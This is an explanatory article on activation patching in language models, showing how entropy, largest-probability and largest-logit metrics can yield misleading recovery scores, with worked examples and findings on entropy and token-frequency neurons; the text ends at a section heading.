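# Activation patching in language models: why confidence-based metrics can give misleading recovery scores

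## What does a recovery score in activation patching measure?

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. A researcher runs a language model on one prompt, saves some of the intermediate numbers it computes (its activations), writes them into a second run on a different prompt, and observes how the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis. Researchers usually summarise the result as a single number, the recovery score, which measures how much of the original behaviour came back. The score's meaning depends on which of many possible quantities they measure at the model's output.

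### From prompt to probabilities

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation in terms of a "residual stream", a vector that the model keeps at every token position. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents the token. Each layer then adds to it twice. First the attention heads add information from this and earlier positions, and then a feed-forward block, or MLP, transforms what the position already holds and adds the result. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector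 and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to produce the logits, which are raw scores for each token in the vocabulary (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026).

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. Writing $z_v$ for the logit of token $v$,

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}, \qquad \log p_v = z_v - \log\sum_u e^{z_u}.$$

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change any probability, so only the differences between logits affect the prediction. The second formula subtracts the same term from each token's logit, so the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

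Entropy, $H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, measures how widely the model spreads its probability across tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely (about 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, using natural logarithms). Low entropy means the model is confident, regardless of which token it favors.

A researcher can patch the residual stream at any layer and token position. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model often used for this work, has 12 layers, so a 14-token prompt gives 168 residual-stream vectors to patch. Researchers can also patch smaller components, such as the output of one MLP, one of the 12 attention heads in a layer, or a single neuron. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend starting with coarse patches and then moving to finer ones.

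### One experiment from start to finish

The natural next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" is "Mary". Predicting it is an example of a task called indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains in some detail how GPT-2 small does this task. Changing one token, the second "John", to "Mary" gives the corrupted prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", where the natural next word is "John".

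1. Run the model on the clean prompt and cache its activations. This is the clean run.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record its output. This is the corrupted run.
3. Pick a site, say the residual stream entering layer 6 at the tenth token, where the two prompts differ.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, and at that site overwrite the activation with the cached clean one. Everything before the site is as it was in the corrupted run, and everything that depends on it afterwards takes the clean value into account. This is the patched run.
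5. Read the final logits, and check how far the output has moved from "John" towards "Mary".
6. Repeat for the other sites.

Position-by-position patching needs two prompts with the same number of tokens, so that each token in one has a counterpart in the other. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) therefore limits its patching to replaced and misspelled words, and excludes any pair whose token counts still differ.

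In a sweep across the residual stream of GPT-2 small, the early-layer patches that bring back "Mary" are at the tenth token. Around layers 7 and 8, the effective patches move to the last token. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that certain attention heads carry information about the repeated name from its second occurrence to the end of the sentence.

Patching only detects computation that differs between the two prompts. Both call for a name, so the components that make the model produce a name at all do the same thing in both runs, and patching cannot reveal them. Changing the corrupted prompt changes which components patching finds. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if a third person, Alice, hands over the bag in that prompt, no name occurs twice, and patching then picks up components that respond to the repetition itself.

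### Restoring and breaking

The procedure above, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, copies clean activations into a corrupted run. It tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse procedure, noising, copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the clean values are necessary for the behaviour.

The two tests can disagree. Suppose a component C fires only if both A and B carry the right signal. Denoising misses both, because restoring one does nothing while the other is still wrong. Noising finds both, because corrupting either one breaks the output. Now suppose C needs only one of the two. Denoising finds both A and B, and noising finds neither, because the one left intact is enough for C to fire. The second case occurs in real models. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that start copying the right name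 when the heads that normally do so are disabled.

A denoising patch can also succeed when the patched component did little to compute the answer. A late-layer activation from the clean run already reflects the clean versions of everything upstream of it, so patching it in can restore the answer. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains patching to non-experts, says only that a shift in the output means the activation was causally sufficient "in the target context". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly hold in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that such interventions support claims about effects on a chosen metric over a set of prompts, but not claims to have found *the* mechanism.

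### Noise or a swapped token

A researcher can also corrupt a prompt without writing a second one. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject ("The Space Needle"), and then restored clean activations one at a time to see which brought back the answer "Seattle". The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same method at the same noise level.

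Some scores compare the right answer with a particular wrong one. Swapping a token, as in the John and Mary pair, supplies that wrong answer, because the corrupted prompt has a definite answer of its own. Adding noise doesn't give the prompt a new answer, so the researcher has to choose the wrong answer separately.

The choice of corruption also affects where the important activations seem to be. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two corruptions on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last token of the subject. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, while token swaps produced hardly any peak there. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher under noise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, token swaps gave the sharper result.

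They think noisy embeddings are unlike anything in the model's training and partly break its normal workings. One attention head in the first layer, which helps with indirect object identification on ordinary sentences, appeared to hurt performance under noise. They call this evidence tentative but still recommend swaps. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend swaps, and add that with slightly weaker noise the model can sometimes still get the answer right, which leaves little to restore.

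### The recovery formula

Let $M$ be the behavioural scalar, meaning the one number, computed from the model's output, that stands for the behaviour. The recovery score is

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

*Beyond Patching* (2026) calls this clean/corrupted scoring the standard protocol. All three values must use the same scalar, computed for the same answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count letters, scores both the clean and corrupted runs on the clean prompt's correct answer, although the corrupted prompt has a different correct answer. In the running example, this means measuring support for "Mary" for all three values.

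For example, let $M$ be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and suppose it is 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run. If a patch brings $M$ to 1.75, then $R = 5.25/7 = 0.75$. A score of 0 means that $M$ is still at its corrupted value, and a score of 1 means that it is back at its clean value. In this example the two names tie at $R = 0.5$, so after a patch that scores 0.4 the model still ranks "John" above "Mary", even though the patch has recovered 40% of the gap.

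The score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A patched value of −4.2 gives $R = -0.1$, which means the clean activation pushed the scalar further from its clean value than the corruption did. This can happen because some heads, such as those Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, reliably write *against* the right name, so copying in their clean output can lower the margin. A patched value of 4.2 gives $R = 1.1$, which overshoots full recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda describe how a circuit can appear "more than fully recovered" when it includes helpful components but leaves out the ones that counteract them, and they regard the problem as unsolved. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies models that read values off bar charts, reports scores outside the range without clipping them. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) also allows for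 such scores, and warns that a very small denominator can make them enormous.

### Where the method came from

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea of treating a model's internals as steps in a causal chain to language-model research in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They measured gender bias as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". In their example, this ratio was about 0.14 after "The nurse said that" and about 13.1 after "The man said that". To measure how much of the change passed through a given neuron, they kept the "nurse" sentence and set that neuron to its value under "man". Meng and colleagues introduced the clean, corrupted and restored runs for factual recall, and measured the probability of the right answer in each. They reported the total effect (clean minus corrupted) and the indirect effect (restored minus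 corrupted). The recovery score is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. In GPT-2 XL the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points and the strongest average indirect effect at the subject was 8.7, a ratio of about 0.47. Wang and colleagues used the logit difference between the two names, and refined the intervention into path patching, which replaces a component's signal only along chosen routes to later components. They used these and other tools to assemble a circuit of 26 attention heads.

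So the founding papers already used three different scalars: a ratio, a probability and a logit difference.

### What can go into the formula

The formula works with all of them because it requires only that $M$ differ between the clean and corrupted runs. Replacing $M$ with $aM + b$, for any nonzero $a$, leaves $R$ unchanged because the shift and the factor cancel. This holds for negative $a$ too, so entropy and minus entropy give identical recovery scores. $R$ therefore doesn't indicate whether a change in $M$ is better or worse, only where the patched run falls on a line from the corrupted value to the clean one.

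In the table, $r$ is the right answer ("Mary" in the example) and $f$ is the foil, the specific wrong answer to compare it with ("John").

| Behavioural scalar | Formula | What the researcher must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | $\max_v z_v$ | nothing |
| Largest probability | $\max_v p_v$ | nothing |
| Entropy | $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$ | nothing |
| Logit of the right answer | $z_r$ | $r$ |
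| Probability of the right answer | $p_r$, or $\log p_r$ | $r$ |
| Contrastive margin | $\log p_r - \log p_f$; for single tokens, $z_r - z_f$ | $r$ and $f$ |
| Accuracy | 1 if $r$ has the largest logit, otherwise 0; averaged over prompts | $r$ |
| KL divergence from the clean run | $\sum_v p_v^{\text{clean}} \log\left(p_v^{\text{clean}} / p_v\right)$ | the clean run's full distribution |

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The clean run's divergence from itself is zero, so the recovery score becomes $1 - D_{\text{patched}}/D_{\text{corrupted}}$, which cannot exceed 1. For answers of several tokens, the margin uses token log-probabilities summed over each whole answer, as *Inside VLM Chart Reading* does for multi-digit numbers.

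Logit difference and probability can give quite different pictures of the same model on the same prompts. Across 100,000 sentences of the John and Mary type, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the right name above the other 99.3% of the time, but the mean probability of the right name was only 49%. A logit difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names, so most of the remaining probability presumably goes to other words. Raising the logits of those words lowers the probability of the right name but doesn't change the logit difference.

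*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists "metric sufficiency" among the assumptions behind activation patching, meaning that the behavioural metric has to reflect the property the researcher wants to explain. Calculating a recovery score does not test this assumption. It is most likely to fail for the confidence scalars in the first three rows of the table. Their formulas do not contain $r$, so they can return to their clean values while the model predicts the wrong name.

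## How can confidence recover while the answer gets worse?

Suppose a patched run produces the same logits as the clean run, except that the logits for "Mary" and "John" are swapped. The model now predicts "John", the wrong name, with the same probability that the clean run gave "Mary". The largest logit, largest probability and entropy all equal their clean values, so recovery on each of them is 100%.

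### Trading labels

The same thing can happen with any tokens. Let $\pi$ be a permutation of the vocabulary, meaning a rule that takes the same list of logits and deals them out to different tokens. Then

$$\max_v (\pi z)_v = \max_v z_v, \qquad \max_v p_v(\pi z) = \max_v p_v(z), \qquad H(\pi z) = H(z).$$

Reordering a list of logits doesn't change its largest value. It also doesn't change the sums in the softmax and entropy formulas, so each probability moves with its logit and the entropy stays the same.

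Whether an answer is right depends on which token has the highest logit, and a confidence scalar discards that information before anyone applies the recovery formula. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so for any output in which it is confident of the right token, at least 50,256 other outputs, each with a different wrong token on top, have the same three confidence values.

The argument applies to every scalar that treats all tokens alike, including the gap between the largest and second-largest logits. This gap is easy to mistake for the contrastive margin, but when "Mary" and "John" are the top two tokens, it equals the margin's absolute value. It is 3 whether the model prefers "Mary" or "John" by 3.

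### Three patches on three tokens

A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to work out the recovery scores. Take "Mary" (right), "John" (wrong) and some third word, and list their logits in that order. The clean run gives (5, 2, 0) and the corrupted run gives (1, 2, 0), so the corruption has lowered "Mary" by 4 and left the rest alone. Now consider three possible results of a patch:

- Patch A raises "John" from 2 to 4.5.
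- Patch B multiplies all three corrupted logits by 3.
- Patch C adds 3 to all three corrupted logits.

The table gives each scalar's value, with its recovery in brackets.

| Run | Logits | Largest logit | Largest probability | Entropy | Margin, "Mary" minus "John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (5, 2, 0) | 5 | 0.946 | 0.228 | 3 |
| Corrupted | (1, 2, 0) | 2 | 0.665 | 0.832 | −1 |
| Patch A | (1, 4.5, 0) | 4.5 (83%) | 0.960 (105%) | 0.190 (106%) | −3.5 (−62.5%) |
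| Patch B | (3, 6, 0) | 6 (133%) | 0.950 (101%) | 0.207 (104%) | −3 (−50%) |
| Patch C | (4, 5, 3) | 5 (100%) | 0.665 (0%) | 0.832 (0%) | −1 (0%) |

Under Patch A, the probability of "Mary" drops from 0.245 to 0.029, and "John" goes from about 2.7 times as likely as "Mary" to about 33 times. The margin of "Mary" over "John" falls by 2.5, although full recovery required it to rise by 4. The largest logit still recovers 2.5 of the 3 units between its corrupted and clean values, because the formula compares John's logit in the patched run with Mary's in the clean run. Entropy recovery passes 100% because the patched model assigns slightly more probability to "John" than the clean model assigned to "Mary".

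Patch B multiplies every difference between logits by 3, so the lead of "John" grows from 1 to 3. Multiplying by a positive number can't change the order of the tokens, so a patch that only does this never corrects a wrong answer. Patch B makes the model more confident in whichever token it already ranked first, and if that had been "Mary", her lead would have grown too.

Patch C adds the same constant to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Recovery is correctly zero when measured by entropy, largest probability or margin, but full when measured by the largest logit. Such shifts can arise in real models, because any change in the final vector that points along the average row of the unembedding matrix raises the average logit. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* subtracts the mean logit before any comparison, because the offset varies from layer to layer.

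Subtracting the mean fixes the problem with Patch C, but it doesn't make the largest logit a good measure of the task. In this example, the centred largest logit is 2.67 in the clean run, 1 in the corrupted run and 2.67 after Patch A, so centring raises Patch A's recovery from 83% to 100%.

### Which way entropy should move

Lower entropy means higher confidence, and the clean run is more confident than the corrupted run here, so recovering confidence means reducing entropy. The difference from corrupted to clean is 0.228 − 0.832 = −0.604. Patch A changes entropy by −0.642, which gives a recovery score of −0.642 / −0.604 = 1.06. A plot of raw entropy therefore slopes down where a plot of recovery slopes up.

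The corrupted run can be more confident than the clean run when the altered prompt has an obvious answer of its own. The denominator is then positive, so a positive recovery score means that the patch made the model less sure.

### Real repairs can look like damage

Confidence scalars can also stay flat or fall when the answer improves. Suppose a patch raises the logit for "Mary" from 1 to 2 and changes nothing else, giving logits of (2, 2, 0). The two names then have equal logits, and the margin has recovered 25%. Recovery is 0% by largest logit, −9% by entropy, and −70% by largest probability.

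This happens because a model with two leading candidates is least sure when they tie. If the two names hold nearly all the probability and the margin is $m$, the largest probability is about

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-|m|}},$$

which depends on the size of $m$ and not on its sign. On the way from a margin of −1 to a margin of 3, the model has to pass through zero. Confidence first falls and then rises, and a partial repair can land in the dip. A researcher who ranked sites by entropy recovery would put a site with the effect of Patch A at the top of the list, and this one below sites that do nothing.

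*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, advises choosing a metric that isolates the behaviour of interest. It also recommends corrupted prompts that remove the relevant information and change as little else as possible, since otherwise a patch may recover the metric "for an accidental reason". When the metric is a confidence scalar, careful prompts don't rule out accidental recovery. The John and Mary prompts differ by one token, but the arithmetic above still applies to them.

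### Why confidence looks like a fair substitute

Confidence can be the behaviour under study, as in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026). It can also be used as a proxy for correctness, which is convenient because measuring it requires no answer key. Language models also tend to be fairly well calibrated on question answering, meaning that the probability they give an answer roughly matches how often such answers are correct. If more confident answers are usually better, a patch that raises the model's confidence would seem to have helped.

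Calibration describes an average over ordinary inputs, but a patched run is a mixture of two runs that no ordinary text would produce. Swapping a token adds another problem, because "John" is the right answer to the corrupted prompt. Anything that helps the model process that prompt better will make it more confident in "John", and so further from "Mary", while it remains well calibrated.

Even with no intervention at all, confidence can be a weak guide to correctness. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The model always emitted its most probable token, so the average probability of its emitted tokens is the largest-probability scalar extended to a whole answer. This average was about 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for incorrect ones, with heavy overlap between the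 two groups. The five most confident fabrications sat at about 0.95, above the average for correct answers. (The model also graded the answers, although a second system with web search agreed with it substantially.)

Kazei also changed the model's hidden state before it began to answer. Pushing the state along any of three directions turned most fabricated answers into the opening words of a refusal, though only about a third went on to become actual refusals. This model's refusals are also fluent and high in probability, so an intervention can move it from a confident wrong answer to a confident statement of ignorance, and a single confidence score may not distinguish the two.

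Confidence also depends on what kind of token comes next. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) measured it by token type in five models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Entropy was roughly 8 to 17 times as high on tokens the study classes as semantic as on digits. In Qwen3-8B, it was 0.46 on semantic tokens and 0.03 on digits. A patch that led a model to write a digit instead of a word could therefore greatly lower entropy, whether or not the digit was correct.

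### Neurons that turn all the logits up or down

Patch B would require some part of the model to multiply every logit by a common factor. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies neurons that do something close to this. Earlier researchers had found them in GPT-2 and named them entropy neurons. They are in the last MLP layer and have unusually large output weights, but their output has almost no direct effect on the logits. This is odd because training penalises large weights, so we would expect the weights of a neuron that did nothing to shrink.

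The explanation lies in the normalisation just before the unembedding. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the final residual vector and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a neuron adds a vector $u$ that the unembedding matrix $W_U$ maps to nearly zero. Leaving out the subtraction of the mean and the learned adjustments, and writing $\sigma$ for the standard deviation,

$$W_U\,\frac{x+u}{\sigma(x+u)} \;\approx\; \frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma(x+u)}\; W_U\,\frac{x}{\sigma(x)}.$$

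The vector $u$ adds nothing to any logit directly, but it makes the residual vector larger, so the normalisation divides by a larger number. This shrinks all the logits by the same factor, so entropy rises. Removing $u$ makes them grow again.

This requires directions that the unembedding matrix barely amplifies, and GPT-2 small has them. Its unembedding matrix maps 768 numbers to 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues sorted the directions in the 768-dimensional space by how strongly the matrix amplifies them, and found that the amplification drops sharply to almost nothing for about the last dozen. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these directions.

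To check that the neurons act through the normalisation, they fixed one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss (the negative log-probability of the token that actually comes next), once normally and once with the divisor frozen at its original value. For 100 random neurons, freezing the divisor made no significant difference. For the six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. The share of the effect that passed through the normalisation was about 80% in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models they tested. The description of entropy neurons as only rescaling the logits therefore fits some model families much better than others.

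The result most relevant to recovery scores comes from the strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B. Stolfo and colleagues set this neuron back to its average whenever it rose above it. Entropy fell, and so did the loss on tokens the model had been predicting correctly, but the loss rose on tokens it had been getting wrong. This change made the model more confident on both kinds of token and made its wrong predictions worse. Patch B is a small example of the same effect.

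The normal role of neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small has been interpreted as hedging. The neuron slightly raises the loss on correct predictions but prevents very large losses on confident mistakes. In one passage, the model assigned a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes". Something else followed, and the neuron's activity at that point reduced the loss.

This can change confidence substantially. Stolfo and colleagues repeated a 100-token passage, which makes the second copy very easy to predict. When they fixed neuron 2378's activation during the second copy at its average from the first, entropy dropped by up to 70%. On shorter repeats that occur naturally in web text, it dropped by up to 20%.

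The factor of 3 in Patch B is extreme. It would require the directions that the unembedding ignores to hold eight-ninths of the residual vector's variance, and the patch to remove all of it. For a factor of 1.5, the patch would have to remove a bit over half of the vector's variance. In the three-token example, this smaller factor would give an entropy recovery of 35% and a margin recovery of −12.5%, so the two metrics would still disagree in sign.

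A patch can change an entropy neuron's activation indirectly, through an earlier component. Neuron 2378, for example, responds to repeated text, partly because of an attention head in layer 5 that detects repetition. When Stolfo and colleagues forced this head to attend only to the first token of the text, the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. Patching a head in the middle of the model can therefore change confidence at the output through a neuron in the last MLP. This pathway may well be active in the John and Mary prompts, since they depend on a repeated name, but Stolfo and colleagues didn't test them.

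### What later work found about entropy neurons

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) provides a strong test of the mechanism. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues took the standard deviation that each of GPT-2's normalisation steps divides by and replaced it with a fixed number, one step at a time, training the model briefly after each replacement to let it adapt. If entropy neurons work by changing this divisor, they should have no effect once it is constant. In the original GPT-2 Medium, fixing the activation of any of the top three entropy neurons at its average increased the loss. This effect disappeared in the version without LayerNorm.

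The altered model was also more confident and worse calibrated, with average entropy down from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the disabled neurons explain only part of this. Ordinary extra training, with LayerNorm left in place, had also weakened the neurons somewhat.

Entropy neurons do not account for every difference in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained further, for example to follow instructions. These versions differ in confidence from the base models, but their entropy neurons overlapped heavily with those of the base models and had very similar weights.

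*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) found that entropy neurons sometimes change a model's answer as well as its confidence. The prompts made a false statement and then began to repeat it, as in "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Fixing 12 entropy neurons at their average values changed Phi-1.5's answer to this prompt from "English" to "Japanese".

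Such switches were rare. Among prompts where Phi-1.5 had originally answered from its own knowledge, 0.4% moved to copying the false statement, against 0.2% when the researchers fixed random neurons instead. The effect was clearer on prompts where the model had given neither the true nor the false answer, with 2.5% moving to copying, against 0.3% for random neurons. Tighidet and colleagues also report shifts towards copying in Llama-3-8B (6.2%), GPT-2 (3.3%) and Pythia-1.4B (2%).

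A pure rescaling of the logits can't reorder them, so these switches most likely come from the small part of the neurons' output that the unembedding maps to logits. Treating the neurons as changing only confidence is therefore a good approximation for most tokens, but a poor one when two candidates have nearly equal logits. Such near-ties are common in the middle of a patching sweep, when a patch has undone only part of the corruption.

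### Neurons that favour common or rare words

Stolfo and colleagues also identified a new group, which they named token-frequency neurons. When a model has little to go on, a sensible guess is to predict each word about as often as it occurs in general. This baseline is the unigram distribution. In Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, they found that the less confident the model was, the closer its output came to this distribution. Some neurons in the last layer help to control the distance by changing each logit roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency:

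$$z_v' \approx z_v + c\,\log f_v,$$

where $f_v$ is the frequency of token $v$ in the training text and $c$ depends on how active the neuron is.

To find token-frequency neurons, Stolfo and colleagues again fixed neurons at their average activations. They compared the full change in loss with the change that remained when they held the logits constant along the frequency direction. For token-frequency neurons, much of the change in loss disappeared.

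When one of them, neuron 417 of the last layer, is active, it brings the output closer to the unigram distribution and makes the model less confident. Somewhat counterintuitively, it does this by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model on average predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants, so moving towards the unigram distribution means making them less probable.

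Unlike a rescaling, a frequency shift can change the order of the tokens. The margin between two names moves by $c$ times the difference in their log frequencies. If "John" is twice as common as "Mary", a $c$ of 0.5 moves the margin by about 0.35 in John's favour, regardless of who gave the bag to whom. Comparing the right answer with a foil of similar frequency keeps this effect small, but a confidence scalar lacks this safeguard.

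Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, argue that these neurons are the surface of something simpler. They found one direction in the space of final vectors that by itself produces approximately the unigram distribution when the unembedding matrix turns it into logits. It exists in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models. Any final vector then splits into an amount $\lambda$ of this direction and a remainder that depends on the context, so that

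$$p(v) \propto p_{\text{unigram}}(v)^{\lambda}\; L_{\text{context}}(v).$$

A large $\lambda$ means the model relies heavily on general word frequency. $\lambda$ is high at the start of a passage, falls as coherent text accumulates, and stays high if the tokens are shuffled. On this account, anything that writes along this direction can regulate this reliance, including an attention head or an outside intervention. Patching the residual stream late in the model would carry over the clean run's $\lambda$ along with everything else.

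Liu and colleagues also changed $\lambda$ directly, at every generated token, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct worked through 1,536 grade-school maths problems. The unmodified model got 87.7% right. Reducing $\lambda$ to 65% of its original value cut errors by 14.3%, which works out to an accuracy of about 89.5%. Increasing $\lambda$ made the model worse, as did changes of the same size in a random direction.

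In one problem about sharing cookies at a birthday party, the unmodified model put a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then forgot to count the host. With a smaller $\lambda$, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma, counted the host and got the right answer. "Invited" already had a probability of 16% in the unmodified model, but more common tokens ranked above it.

So the adjustment that regulates how far a model falls back on common words can also determine which answer it gives. All nine models that Liu and colleagues tested made fewer errors at their best setting, but only two of the gains were statistically significant, so the improvement may not be general.

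### Confident answers to a misread question

Entropy and token-frequency neurons act at the end of the computation. Confidence can also persist because the model has formed a coherent but wrong interpretation of the prompt. The clearest evidence comes from diffusion language models. GPT-2 and similar models write from left to right, whereas diffusion models start with all the answer positions hidden and fill them in over several steps, beginning with those they predict most confidently.

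In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2027) tested two such models, LLaDA 8B and DREAM 7B, on problems containing typing errors. They recorded the probability of each token in an answer when the model filled it in, and used the geometric mean of these probabilities as the measure of certainty. Their main comparison used the same 400 grade-school maths prompts with and without swapped characters. With the swaps, LLaDA's accuracy fell from 0.560 to 0.373, while its average certainty fell from 0.988 to 0.982.

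Certainty also barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones on the garbled prompts, where it was only 0.0022 higher for correct answers. The chance that a random correct answer had higher certainty than a random incorrect one fell from 0.666 to 0.575, where 0.5 is a coin toss. LLaDA's internal states still reflected the errors in the text, since a simple classifier could use those states to tell garbled prompts from clean ones almost perfectly.

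Yadav and colleagues suggest that the model repairs the garbled text into a coherent problem and then solves it consistently. If a typo leads it to read "thirteen" as "thirty", for example, every later step can be correct and the answer to the original problem still wrong. Their explanation builds on earlier work suggesting that certainty in diffusion models tracks whether an answer is self-consistent. It is a plausible account of the numbers, but they did not separately check which problem the model was solving.

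It is unclear how far this carries over to left-to-right models. LLaDA's certainty was above 0.95 for 99.2% of its wrong answers on garbled prompts, compared with 2.2% for LLaMA 3 8B. That gap mostly reflects the scale of the scores, since a standard rescaling cut LLaDA's figure to 0.4% without changing how its answers ranked. The left-to-right models ranked answers better than LLaDA on the garbled prompts but were still far from reliable. The chance of ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one was 0.628 for LLaMA 3 8B and 0.612 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

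None of this involved activation patching, but the same thing could plausibly happen in a patched run. Consider the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with noise added to the landmark's name. A patch that restores a few clean activations might give the model enough information to settle on a landmark, but not enough to settle on the right one. The model would then name a city with full confidence, so entropy would return to its clean value even though "Seattle" might be no more likely than before the patch. This is a conjecture, which a researcher can test by checking which city the model names.

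### Prediction quality beyond confidence

If confidence and prediction quality are different, it should be possible to find them separately in a model's activations. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tried to do this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. The probe's target was loss on ordinary text, again the negative log-probability of the actual next token.

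Confidence alone predicts much of this loss, so Carmichael first fitted a line predicting loss from the largest probability and the overall size of the hidden state. He then trained the probe to recognise tokens on which the model did worse than the line predicted. Finally, he measured how well the probe's scores tracked loss after removing everything those two quantities could explain.

In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between a probe's scores and loss was 0.514 before correcting for confidence and the size of the hidden state, and 0.289 after. Also controlling for entropy lowered it to 0.211. Across 14 models from six families, the correction for confidence and hidden state size removed 60.3% of the correlation on average, ranging from 43.8% in GPT-2 small to 75.8%.

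Confidence is a tempting stand-in for prediction quality partly because, as those figures show, most of what a probe detects about quality is confidence. The remainder matters for patching because copying a hidden state that carries both kinds of information into another run transfers both. Recovery measured by entropy may respond to the confidence information while the quality of the answer depends on the rest.

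Carmichael uses "decision quality" to mean only loss that confidence doesn't explain, and he says it doesn't measure sound reasoning or truth. It is also harder to detect in some models than in others. In three Pythia models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, the corrected correlation was only about 0.10, below the 0.15 he treats as the limit of detection. In six other Pythia configurations, it was between 0.21 and 0.38.

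Where the signal existed, a probe trained only on Wikipedia text flagged about one in eight of the question-answering errors that a monitor based on output confidence had missed, when set to flag 20% of answers. However, a probe can detect information in an activation that the model doesn't use. To find out whether a particular patch changes confidence, the answer or both, researchers have to apply the patch and measure more than one scalar on the same run.

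## Does the choice of scalar change what experiments conclude?

A researcher can compute many behavioural scalars from the logits of a single patched run. Comparing them keeps the model, the prompts and the patch fixed, so any difference in the results comes from the scalar. Zhang and Nanda made what they believe was the first systematic comparison of this kind, mainly between the probability of the right answer and the logit difference. The two scalars led to different conclusions about where GPT-2 XL recalls facts.

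### Locating a fact in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues, who scored their patches by probability, had proposed that GPT-2 XL recalls a fact in its early and middle MLP layers while processing the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown". Zhang and Nanda reused their own 145 pairs of factual prompts and again restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, but now at every token position. For each scalar, they summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided the total by the effects at the middle subject tokens.

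| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token swap | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With token swaps, the last subject token looks more than four times as important as the middle ones by probability, but only 22% more important by logit difference. With noise, the middle tokens look more important by logit difference. Zhang and Nanda found the same gap between the scalars with other window sizes, and checked their findings on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The special role of the last subject token therefore depends partly on using probability as the scalar.

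A likely reason is that a small probability grows roughly exponentially with the logit. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 1% in the corrupted run. Raising its logit by 1, 2 or 4 raises this probability by 1.7, 5.9 or 34.5 percentage points. A site that raises the logit by 4 instead of 1 therefore has about 20 times the effect on the probability, which makes weak sites hard to see next to strong ones in the plot.

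### Heads that write against the right answer

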